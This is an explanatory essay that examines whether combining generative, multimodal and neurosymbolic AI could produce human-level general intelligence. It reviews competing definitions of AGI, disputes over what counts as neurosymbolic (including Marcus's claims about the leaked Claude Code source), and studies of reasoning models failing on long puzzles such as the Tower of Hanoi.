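# Combining generative, multimodal and neurosymbolic AI: does it lead to human-level general intelligence?

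## The claim, the three kinds of AI it would combine, and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how to build it. The convergence claim is that the main parts already exist in separate kinds of system and that the remaining job is to join them. On this view, models that generate text and images, models that handle several senses, and systems that couple neural networks to explicit logic will merge, and the merged system will reach human-level general capability. An American policy institute, a large technology company and several groups of academics have made considerably different versions of this claim.

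### The kinds of AI in question

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. A training procedure gives the network examples, measures how wrong its output is, and adjusts the parameters to make the next output a little less wrong. After training on enough photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", the network can sort new photographs fairly well, even though nobody wrote code describing either animal.

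A generative model produces data such as text, images or video. The language models behind chatbots produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with most of the probability going to "Paris". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop can write essays and working code because predicting text well across the whole internet requires a network to learn a good deal about grammar and the world.

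A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one kind of data. For example, it can take a photograph of a bar chart and a written question about which bar is tallest, and answer in words.

Symbolic AI instead starts with rules that people write. In the 1970s, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, researchers asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and turned the answers into a diagnostic program of several hundred if-then rules. Anyone can inspect a program like that and see why it reached its conclusion. But it leaves out whatever the doctors knew and couldn't put into words. This problem is worst for perception. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives the example of a black-and-white image of just 16 by 16 pixels, which can show 2^256 different pictures. That number has 78 digits, far too many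 pictures for people to write a rule for each.

Neurosymbolic AI combines a neural network with symbolic AI. A language model asked how far Chicago is from Tokyo may give a plausible wrong number, because it only generates likely text. Belle and Marcus describe a 2023 fix in which an extension to ChatGPT turned the question into a formal query and Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers from stored data, looked up the distance. This is loose integration, in which the two parts stay separate and exchange inputs and outputs. Tight integration puts the logic into the network itself or into its training. In a 2025 article from the University of Colorado Boulder, the computer scientist Alvaro Velasquez suggests training a model on data while also programming in rules such as the laws of thermodynamics, in the hope that it will learn faster from fewer examples. There are many other ways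 to combine the two, none of them dominant according to Communications of the ACM, and researchers dispute how much integration a system needs to count as "neurosymbolic".

The three labels describe different aspects of a system, so one system can fit all of them. "Generative" describes what a model produces, "multimodal" describes which kinds of data it handles, and "neurosymbolic" describes how it was built. A chatbot that reads a photographed bill and calls a calculator to add up the items is already all three, if "neurosymbolic" is used loosely. The three have therefore been combined to some extent, but it is still unclear how far the combination goes and whether it leads to AGI.

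### What would count as AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition available. Its 33 authors include Marcus, a long-standing critic of purely neural AI. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built up over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. It takes ten domains from the theory and gives each one 10 points, so that 100 means AGI. It scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

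| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Vision and hearing are two of the ten domains, and 8 of the 10 points for working memory are for remembering sounds, images, or the two together. A text-only system therefore misses at least 28 points and can score no more than 72 out of 100, however well it reasons. This definition makes multimodality part of what AGI means, so no experiment is needed to show that AGI requires it. Seeing and hearing also account for 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4.

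The same definition doesn't give symbolic AI this advantage. A purely neural system with full marks in mathematics and reasoning would qualify, because the scoring doesn't depend on how the system earned them. If anything, the paper's argument weighs against symbolic AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a model's reliance on external search as a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a weakness in its own memory. A critic could extend that complaint to loose integration, in which a language model relies on an outside logic solver.

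How much multimodality AGI requires depends on choices the authors made, and they admit that other weightings would be reasonable. They left out bodily skills on purpose. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains, smell and touch among them, that appear in the human-ability model and not in theirs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) goes to the other extreme with a measure of generality that averages the cognitive scores and then gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight:

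G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

With scores from 0 to 1, a perfect reasoner without a body would get 0.5 on this formula. It could get 100 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues if it could see and hear.

Other definitions measure different things. OpenAI's founding charter ties AGI to doing most economically valuable work better than people do. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, looks at how efficiently a system learns new skills on tasks it hasn't seen before, so a large store of practised skills counts for little. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current generative systems already are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. It compares the claim with five families of definition. The claim met only the one based on raw task performance and failed three others.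 The result for the economic family was undecided for lack of evidence about replaced labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may well be out of date, but the spread between them is useful because it shows how much the answer depends on the definition.

Some people think AGI already exists. In September 2026, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quoted Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He means that the first large language models, though barely articulate, could do an open-ended range of things nobody had trained them to do. If that is the right test, generative models passed it years ago and the convergence claim is false about AGI. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term early, disagrees in the same article.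 He argues that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the internet first. OpenAI announced that month that AGI may have arrived, or be imminent, with its model Astra.

### Who makes the claim, and in what words

The policy institute is the Special Competitive Studies Project, whose team earlier worked with the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues, 2024) is the institute's version of the claim, written in September 2024 and updated that November. Its "three ways" differ from the three kinds of AI above, and the word "neurosymbolic" does not appear in it. The first way is the continued growth of generative models. The second is a batch of 18 techniques and functions, from multimodality and planning to memory and program-writing, that improve and combine with one another and with language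 models. The third is better computing, chips, data centres, networks and energy. These trends then "combine to create the fourth way to AGI".

They argue for the combination with a thought experiment in which the AI of 2024 gains better reasoning, planning, creativity, memory and sensing, and becomes "something much more general". Such an AI would be more general, but the experiment assumes that these additions can be made and will work together, and both assumptions are in doubt. They concede that big questions remain about how and when the trends will combine.

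Maykish and colleagues also expected "a more powerful form of AI" within "the next 12-18 months", a forecast that is easy to misread as a date for AGI. Counted from the paper's November version, that period ended in May 2026 at the latest. More powerful models did come, including GPT-5, but the forecast was so vague that it would have been hard to get wrong.

IBM Research's *Neuro-symbolic AI*, a page about its own work, presents the approach as "a pathway to achieve artificial general intelligence". Francesca Rossi, an IBM Fellow and past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is more cautious. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most of the association's surveyed members doubt that neural networks alone will reach human level. In *Beyond big models*, an interview with IBM staff writer Brodsky, Rossi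 calls for "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger". She gives a modest example in which a language model generates an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense. She hedges on AGI because "different people mean different things" by the term. IBM sells AI systems and has an interest in the idea that model size isn't all that matters, which is a reason to look for the same view elsewhere.

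Belle and Marcus think neurosymbolic AI is "likely necessary for progress". They argue that reliable answers about objects require a model of the world, and that neurosymbolic methods can supply one. But they add that it is "not sufficient on its own" and warn against treating it as a magic bullet for general-purpose AI. They also write that, unless one believes scaling is all you need, it is hard to see what besides neurosymbolic methods could rigorously deal with knowledge and correctness. This overlooks people who reject pure scaling but want a different kind of neural network, including many who work at well-funded companies.

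*Thinking Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), makes the broadest version of the claim and the one closest to full convergence. It defines AGI as broad, human-level reasoning and learning across domains without retraining for each task, and holds that AGI "must arise through integrated perception, embodiment, and grounded reasoning, not scale alone". It describes the limits of today's models as "architectural, not parametric", meaning that more parameters won't remove them, and includes neurosymbolic systems among its proposed building blocks. This version is also the least supported by its authors' own work, because the survey reviews other people's research and its own proposal is a single sentence about splitting intelligence into components (spatial, sequential, social and so on) and engineering each one separately and together.

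### A weak version and a strong one

So people who sound alike are making different claims. The weak version is that a combined system does some worthwhile tasks better than its parts do. Rossi's checking example relies only on this version. The strong version is either that the combination is necessary for AGI, so no system will get there without it, or that it is sufficient, so any system that has it will get there. Qureshi and colleagues claim something close to necessity. Belle and Marcus cautiously claim that the combination is necessary for progress, and deny outright that it is sufficient. The paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project leans towards sufficiency without arguing for it.

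Evidence for the weak version of the claim barely supports the strong one. A calculator helps a bookkeeper, but that doesn't show that the bookkeeper couldn't do the sums without it, let alone that a bookkeeper with a calculator can run the company. Transformer described an example from Unreasonable Labs, a neurosymbolic start-up, which reported that its system had come up with a layered, butterfly-wing structure for a 3D-printed sheet that needed to be strong, flexible and light. The reporter and her editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose language model, and got a similar design that looked passable to their "admittedly untrained eyes". Two journalists' impressions of a design file are weak evidence, but comparing a hybrid system with a general-purpose model is the right test, and reports of hybrid successes often omit it.

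### The four premises

Behind the convergence claim stand four premises, and each could turn out false in its own way.

Complementarity is the premise that each kind of AI has something another lacks. It seems plausible in principle. Neural networks can process images and speech, for which writing rules is impractical. Rules can exclude an output entirely, whereas a network spreads probability over possible outputs and may favour one that breaks a constraint. But if larger or better-trained networks came to reason as reliably as a logic program, the symbolic part would add nothing new. The premise would also fail if one part's weakness undermined the other's strength. For example, a solver's answer is only as good as the formula it receives, and Belle and Marcus cite tests from 2023 in which language models lacked the common sense to turn word problems into the right calculation.

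The necessity premise is that general capability needs all three kinds of AI. One system that met an agreed definition of AGI without, say, any symbolic part would refute it. But there is no agreed definition, and if a code interpreter counts as a symbolic part, as Belle and Marcus are inclined to think, then nearly every serious AI product has one somewhere and the counterexample can never appear. To be testable, the premise has to name in advance the symbolic machinery that a system can't do without.

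Another premise, feasibility, is that engineers can combine the three kinds of AI without losing their strengths. It would be false if adding logic always made a system learn more slowly or handle fewer tasks, or if the system didn't keep following the logic. Belle and Marcus, who favour the approach, acknowledge that a network trained under logical rules may break them afterwards, and that some networks learn different concepts from the ones their designers intended.

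Momentum, the premise that the combination is already under way, should be the easiest to check, but the answer depends on what counts as neurosymbolic. AI companies now train their models on code and mathematics tasks in which the reward depends on a checker, a program that mechanically decides whether an answer is correct. The evidence of momentum is overwhelming if this training counts, but looks thin if only companies that set out to build neurosymbolic systems do. According to Transformer, Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March 2026, while a world-model start-up and a reinforcement-learning start-up each raised more than $1 billion. One funding round is a poor sample of a field, but a ratio of more than seventy to one is hard to dismiss. The premise would be false if the leading systems stopped adding symbolic parts, or started removing them as the networks improved.

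If all four premises hold, complementarity and feasibility together give the weak version of the claim. Necessity means that AGI won't come without the combination, and momentum means that the combination is coming. But none of the four implies that the combination will be enough to reach human level. That conclusion requires a further assumption, that the three kinds of AI together leave out nothing important.

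The scores in the table give some reason to doubt it. GPT-5 got zero out of ten for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience, and adding another sense or a logic engine would not obviously supply that. An advocate could answer that a symbolic database is a memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fetching facts from a store is no substitute for memory that changes how the system behaves. They suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's own weights. They conclude that a system with 90 points in all but none for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia.

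People with other views on how to reach AGI reject different parts of this argument. Those who think scaling is enough expect more parameters, data and computation to give neural networks whatever they still lack, with little change of method. Those who put world models first, most famously Yann LeCun, think a system has to learn how situations change and what its actions lead to, and that predicting text won't teach it this. Those who put reinforcement learning first, such as David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, expect general intelligence to come from trial and error in the system's own experience, without human examples to imitate. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, doesn't take a side. He thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and he puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%.

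## What counts as neurosymbolic AI

Researchers use the word "neurosymbolic" for anything from a chatbot with a calculator to a network whose connections encode logical rules. The necessity and momentum premises both depend on which of these systems count as neurosymbolic.

### Kautz's six types

Most discussions start from a list that the American computer scientist Henry Kautz presented in a 2020 lecture, *The Third AI Summer*. He sorted systems by how the neural and symbolic parts fit together:

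1. Symbols go in and symbols come out, with a neural network in between. A language model that translates English into French is an example.
2. A symbolic program is in charge and calls a neural network when it needs one. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go player, searches a tree of possible moves and uses a network to pick out the promising ones.
3. A neural network turns raw data into symbols and passes them on to a symbolic program. In the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, a network identifies the objects in a picture and a program answers questions about them, such as how many cubes are red.
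4. A symbolic program produces training data for a neural network, which then works alone. Researchers have trained networks to solve integrals on examples from algebra software.
5. Designers turn rules into the structure of a network or into part of its training. Logic Tensor Networks, for example, convert logical statements into numbers that training pushes towards "true".
6. A neural network calls on a symbolic reasoner. People often give ChatGPT's use of Wolfram Alpha as the example, although Kautz described something more ambitious, symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine.

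The list includes any network that takes in symbols and outputs symbols, so it includes every language model, even one that never applies an explicit rule. It therefore helps describe a system but is nearly useless for deciding whether the system is neurosymbolic.

### Integration, hybrids and scales

d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, rules out plain language models. Having symbols as input and output doesn't make a model neurosymbolic, he writes, and neither does being written in a programming language like Python.

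He separates integration from hybrid systems. By integration he means that the network itself does the reasoning, because its designers have built logic into its architecture or its loss (the measure of error that training reduces). A hybrid system keeps its neural and symbolic parts separate, as when a proof assistant checks a language model's output. Integration in his sense corresponds to tight integration, and hybrid systems correspond to loose integration.

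D'Avila Garcez's own hopes rest on integration through a repeated cycle in which researchers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about them formally, and train the results back into a more compact network. Suppose a network has learned from pictures which of two block towers is taller. If researchers can extract the general rule (when A is taller than B, and B than C, A is also taller than C), it holds for any number of towers. The same rule also applies to the values of handwritten digits, even though a picture of a 7 doesn't show that it is greater than a 3. D'Avila Garcez calls extraction the main bottleneck and thinks it may be impossible for networks as large as today's language models.

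He also co-wrote a much more permissive scheme with 16 others. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places systems on four scales, reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, instead of treating the matter as a yes-or-no question. Reasoning runs from a network's implicit pattern-matching to formal logic. Assurances are guarantees that a system meets its requirements, and they range from a network that somebody has to test from outside to one whose architecture makes violations impossible. Interfacing is how well people and the system can exchange knowledge, which can differ by direction. For example, a user can give AlphaGo new rules but can't get an explanation of a move. Learning starts with programs that have only hand-written knowledge, followed by networks trained on data alone, networks trained with the help of rules, and systems that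 revise their rules as they learn.

The scales cover many systems that hardly anyone calls neurosymbolic. Chiatti and colleagues apply them to networks whose training penalises violations of physical laws, to causal graphs, and to ordinary industrial software in which hand-written "glue code" controls what a network can do. They acknowledge that companies developed this last design largely without help from academic neurosymbolic research. It is useful to see what such different systems share, but a plain language model also has a place on all four scales, and they don't mark where neurosymbolic AI begins. They say the scheme is only qualitative so far and still needs formal definitions and metrics.

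Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) take a more practical approach in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper from an October 2026 workshop. They say that symbolic methods are already central to the leading models, though they don't define the field. Their claim covers both the tools a model uses when it runs, such as solvers and proof checkers, and the tools that supervised its training.

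They also correct three misconceptions: that the symbolic part must be differentiable, that symbolic concepts must be independent of one another, and that the approach can't scale. The first affects which systems people count as neurosymbolic. Training works by calculating how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. This needs smooth functions, and a logic program's answer jumps from false to true. Logic can be rewritten as smooth arithmetic, but Marra and colleagues list several ways to avoid this, including abductive learning. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits as 3 and 5, but their known sum is 9. A logic program finds corrections that would give 9, and a corrected reading becomes the network's next training label. The logic program is separate and unmodified, yet it shapes what the network learns. Whether the symbolic part is a separate program therefore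 doesn't determine how closely the two parts are joined.

### Five test cases

None of these authors scored the five systems below. The verdicts come from applying their definitions as written, and a few verdicts could reasonably go the other way.

| System | Kautz's types | d'Avila Garcez: integration | d'Avila Garcez: hybrid | RAIL scales | Marra and colleagues: symbolic tools in use or in training |
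|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that calls a calculator | Yes (6) | No | Yes | Has a place | Yes |
| Coding agent in a harness | Yes (2 and 6) | No | Yes | Has a place | Yes |
| AlphaFold | Unclear, closest to 5 | Partly | Doubtful | Has a place | Doubtful |
| Model trained against a checker, run without it | Yes, roughly (4) | No | Only during training | Has a place | Yes |
| Plain language model writing out a derivation | Yes (1) | No | No | Has a place | No |

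Everyone except those who require integration readily accepts the calculator example as neurosymbolic. A coding agent fits two of Kautz's types because ordinary code calls the model and the model calls tools. d'Avila Garcez also accepts coding agents because they write programs and then have them executed.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is harder to classify. Chiatti and colleagues group it with AlphaGo as a system that combines a neural network with tree search, but this looks like a mistake, because the 2021 version that made AlphaFold famous doesn't use tree search. Its network takes a protein's sequence, along with similar sequences that conventional software has found in databases, and predicts the position of each atom. The designers built some geometry and chemistry into the network and its training, so one can call it neurosymbolic in the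 broad sense that includes physics-based penalties. d'Avila Garcez describes AlphaFold as arguably the greatest achievement of AI to date, but he doesn't call it neurosymbolic.

Models trained against a checker matter most for the convergence claim because so much recent training works this way. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging a model to follow a rule from enforcing the rule. A reward during training only encourages the model, which may still break the rule on the next input. Without the checker, the trained system is a neural network that is more likely to follow the rule. Whether it still counts as neurosymbolic depends on whether the term describes how engineers made a system or what the system contains when it runs.

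A language model on its own may write a derivation that looks just like a logician's, but no program applies a rule to the symbols, and nothing prevents the next line from being wrong.

### The Claude Code dispute

The best-known argument about the definition concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic. The user describes a change to some software, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it is done. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its harness, the software around the model. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) quoted the company blaming human error in packaging the release.

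In April, Marcus declared in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code's source code vindicated what he had been saying for 25 years. He wrote that a file called print.ts is at the centre of Claude Code. The file is 3,167 lines long and is in large part a single if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. Marcus considered this classical symbolic AI, which Anthropic had used because language models are too erratic to trust when a pattern has to be exactly right. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

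The figures come from Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, an article about sloppy engineering at Anthropic. It gives 3,167 lines as the length of a single function inside print.ts, so the file is longer than Marcus thought. Vaughan (2026), in *Claude Code Source Leak*, reports the 486 branch points as a measure of cyclomatic complexity, which programmers use to find code that is hard to test. A badly written payroll program could score just as high. (Marcus does concede in a footnote that the symbolic code is "a mess".)

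His argument depends on what the function does. According to coder-rocks' *Inside Claude Code*, an undated walkthrough of the source code, print.ts handles the mode in which other software controls Claude Code. It reads incoming messages and sorts them by type, such as "interrupt the current turn", "end the session" or "switch to another model". A programmer who opens Claude Code and types a request uses a different, interactive mode. The agent's core loop, in a separate file called query.ts, sends the conversation to the model, runs the tools the model requests, adds the results to the conversation and repeats. 0xlumos's *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* also places the core loop in query.ts, for both modes.

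Tech Trenches partly disagrees. Its list of the function's contents, which comes from a commenter on the forum Hacker News, includes "the agent run loop", login handling and plugin loading. Both accounts may be right, since print.ts has an outer loop that receives messages. But neither describes rules for fixing a bug or designing a program. The model decides how to do those things, while print.ts handles input, output and housekeeping.

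Marcus could have chosen a better example from the same code. 0xlumos found that before Claude Code runs a shell command, it parses the command into a syntax tree and compares each part with explicit rules, so a user can forbid one kind of deletion and allow other commands. This is symbolic AI, although it prevents damage rather than helping to solve the user's problem. Marcus's general point, that a symbolic system does an important part of the work when a model calls code, is stronger still. For example, an agent that runs a test suite gets an exact answer about whether its change passes, while the model alone could only guess.

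But none of this shows that the symbolic parts are why Claude Code is good. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven agent harnesses, including Claude Code. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, the command line. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software problems, its reported results are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times its size. The comparison is rough because the scores are self-reported and come from different models on different dates. Still, it is evidence against the idea that hundreds of if-then branches do much of the problem-solving. The ability to run code, which Mini-SWE-Agent also has, may well matter.

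Marcus had made a similar argument in July 2025 about OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and xAI's Grok 4. Both could write a short program and have an interpreter run it, and xAI's own results showed that Grok 4 did better on a hard exam with tools than without. This comparison was better evidence than a count of branch points because it gave some indication of what the tools contributed.

Critics objected that Marcus had retreated to a weaker claim. They said he used to argue that neural networks lack something essential that symbolic reasoning would supply, but now claimed he had been right because a neural network had ordinary code around it. By that standard, ChatGPT was neurosymbolic when it launched, since it already relied on ordinary code for tasks such as checking passwords.

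In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus proposed that researchers keep deep learning for perception and combine it with symbolic systems for inference and abstraction. He was asking for hybrids long before coding agents existed, so the charge that he changed his position to fit the news is unfair. His case from o3 and Grok 4 is consistent with the 2018 proposal, because an interpreter that carries out a calculation fits the role he gave symbols reasonably well. His case from print.ts is a retreat from it, because a function that sorts messages doesn't fit that role. He still calls neurosymbolic AI only a starting point, and thinks trustworthy AI will also need explicit knowledge, reasoning and world models.

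### What this does to the momentum premise

On a wide definition of neurosymbolic AI, the momentum premise is already true. Barbaste and colleagues found that all eleven harnesses retrieve code with exact search and other deterministic tools, and that none uses vector embeddings, a neural method that finds passages of similar meaning. In the eight systems they examined twice, about three months apart, developers were moving rules about the agent's behaviour from the model's written instructions into configuration settings. In both cases engineers chose explicit code where they could have used a neural network, which is evidence of a trend.

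But the wide version predicts very little. A company can fulfil it by running a language model in a loop with a command line, as the largest AI companies have all done. We can't conclude anything about AGI from their continuing to do so.

A narrow definition, which requires designers to build logic into the network or its loss, gives a real prediction but one with much less evidence. In December 2025 d'Avila Garcez wrote that the industry's leaders had not adopted neurosymbolic AI as mainstream. Less than a year later, Marra and colleagues stated that symbolic methods are already central to the leading models. The industry changed in between, but most of the disagreement is probably about what "neurosymbolic" means. D'Avila Garcez meant his cycle of extracting and reusing rules, while Marra and colleagues were counting theorem provers and search tools. Chiatti and colleagues would like companies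 to replace their glue code with more principled methods, but they concede that the lack of such methods isn't stopping anyone from releasing products.

### The removal test

One way to check that the label "neurosymbolic" means something is to remove a system's symbolic part, keep the same model, and measure what the system loses. If it loses nothing, the symbolic part wasn't contributing. A plain language model has no symbolic part to remove, so it doesn't qualify, however logical its output looks.

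A fair test of what a symbolic part contributes to a system's ability replaces it with something neural that attempts the same job. For example, the model could do its own arithmetic, with as much computing time as it needs, or a second model could judge whether a proof is valid. Deleting the part isn't enough, because a program can stop working without anything it needs to run, including electricity. Deleting print.ts would disable the mode it handles, but the fair substitute is a simpler message handler, and Claude Code would probably write equally good software with it.

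The AlphaFold team has reported something close to this test. After the 2021 network predicts a structure, a conventional physics program can adjust it. According to their paper in *Nature*, this step removes physically impossible details but doesn't make the predicted shape more accurate. The physics program is therefore useful, but it isn't the source of AlphaFold's success. Testing the geometry inside the network would require a separate experiment, in which a new network is trained without it.

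Models trained against a checker also need to be tested without it, which means training two models that differ only in whether the checker was used. Removing the checker at run time would not test its contribution, because it is already absent by then. Training both models is expensive, and few organisations outside the big AI companies could do it with a leading model.

There is some evidence for coding agents. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who started with a harness that had only a command line and let an automated process improve it. The improved version solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified. When the experimenters tested its components separately, the gains came from the tools, the long-term memory and the middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools), while the system prompt on its own contributed nothing. So harness code can matter a great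 deal, as it does on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. But memory and middleware aren't obviously symbolic reasoning, and a test of the convergence claim would have to separate them from parts such as solvers and checkers. Anthropic may have relevant data, since 0xlumos found a setting named ABLATION_BASELINE in the leaked code, and "ablation" usually means removing a part to see what it contributes.

A large loss in one such test would support complementarity, since it would show that the symbolic part supplies something this model lacks. Necessity is harder to establish, because a better model might not need the symbolic part. Researchers would have to repeat the test on each new generation of models, with the same tasks and substitute. If the loss shrinks towards zero, the symbolic part was making up for a temporary weakness, as advocates of scaling expect. If the loss stays large while the models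 improve at everything else, the case for necessity becomes much stronger.

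## Whether the failures of generative models show that they need symbols

Few researchers have run the removal test, so advocates of neurosymbolic AI usually argue from failures instead. When a language model gets something wrong that a short program gets right, they infer that the model needs a symbolic part. Marcus, for example, writes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that language models have "persistent weaknesses around planning, reasoning and generalization", and calls this a key reason to want hybrids in which classical AI helps with the planning.

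A generative model's failure shows a need for symbols only if neither scale nor better training will remove it, and the failures of language models often don't last. On a scale devised by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 10 for mathematics and GPT-5 scored 10. The best-known reason to expect this trend to continue is Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computation usually beat methods built on human insight. Even a failure that scaling can't fix might have a remedy other than symbols.

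### Long chains of steps

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple recipe solves it. To move n disks, the player uses the recipe to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, then uses the recipe again to put the n − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 127 for seven and 1,023 for ten.

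Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. If its errors are independent, its chance of finishing is:

success = 0.999^(2^n − 1)

That is about 88% for seven disks and 36% for ten. For twenty disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, it is practically zero. A model with a tenth of the error rate would solve ten disks about 90% of the time, but each tenfold reduction in the error rate adds only three or four disks. A program of a few lines that follows the recipe is right for any number of disks. Believers in scaling and believers in symbols can both find support in these results.

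In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer, and those tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The other puzzles were Checker Jumping (swapping two rows of pieces by slides and jumps), River Crossing (ferrying pairs of people without leaving anyone in the wrong company) and Blocks World (rearranging stacks of blocks). The researchers took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. The models couldn't use tools.

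On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. If its errors were independent, solving 18.2% of these 255-move puzzles would imply about 99.3% accuracy per move, which would be an excellent score on most tests. Two other findings look worse for the models. Putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help, even though they then only had to follow it. And as the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, they wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

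The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Marcus dismisses the paper as an error-ridden joke. Its objections still deserve an answer, and some hold up better than others.

One explanation is that the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen calculates that at 10 tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks at most, and cites a model that wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. But Lawsen admits that the collapse came well before that limit. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported where the mistakes occurred. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, too early for a lack of tokens to explain it.

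Lawsen was right, though, that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing at an impossible task. They removed those cases and pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so the models still failed at puzzles that have a solution.

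The most important objection for the convergence claim is that models can write code to solve the puzzle. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk version, they did so with "very high accuracy", although Lawsen ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are well known and probably in the training data. They compare their ban on tools to a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand, knowing that software can do them.

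Both sides have a point, but they measure different abilities. Lawsen's result suggests that the models have learned the procedure, but it doesn't show that they can carry it out, because the program produces its 32,767 moves only when an interpreter runs it. A language model with an interpreter is an example of loose integration, so this defence of language models also supports the weak version of the convergence claim.

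Whether plain models will always fail at long sequences depends on why they fail. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a ten-disk puzzle with scrambled labels, so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. They supplied an explicit rule for finding each move, asked for the first c moves, and varied c. Accuracy collapsed, as it had in the Apple experiments. They attribute this to noise in attention, the mechanism a network uses to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. In their account, small errors add up over a long text until the total crosses a threshold and the model produces a wrong token.

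They also found that the independent-errors formula above fits real models poorly. In their own formula the errors are correlated, and the accumulated error grows in proportion to length. It has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of plausible directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to:

success = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

If errors were independent, a model that gets 100 moves right 90% of the time would get 200 right 81% of the time and 1,000 right 35% of the time. This formula instead gives 44% and 2%. The steep drop comes only from the same small noise building up over more moves, though it looks like a sudden loss of reasoning.

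A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, and the formula failed completely on one of the eight tasks, ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Netrapalli also works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.) But Raju and Netrapalli used the idea to reduce errors. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The network still did all the arithmetic, so better notation can reduce at least some of these errors.

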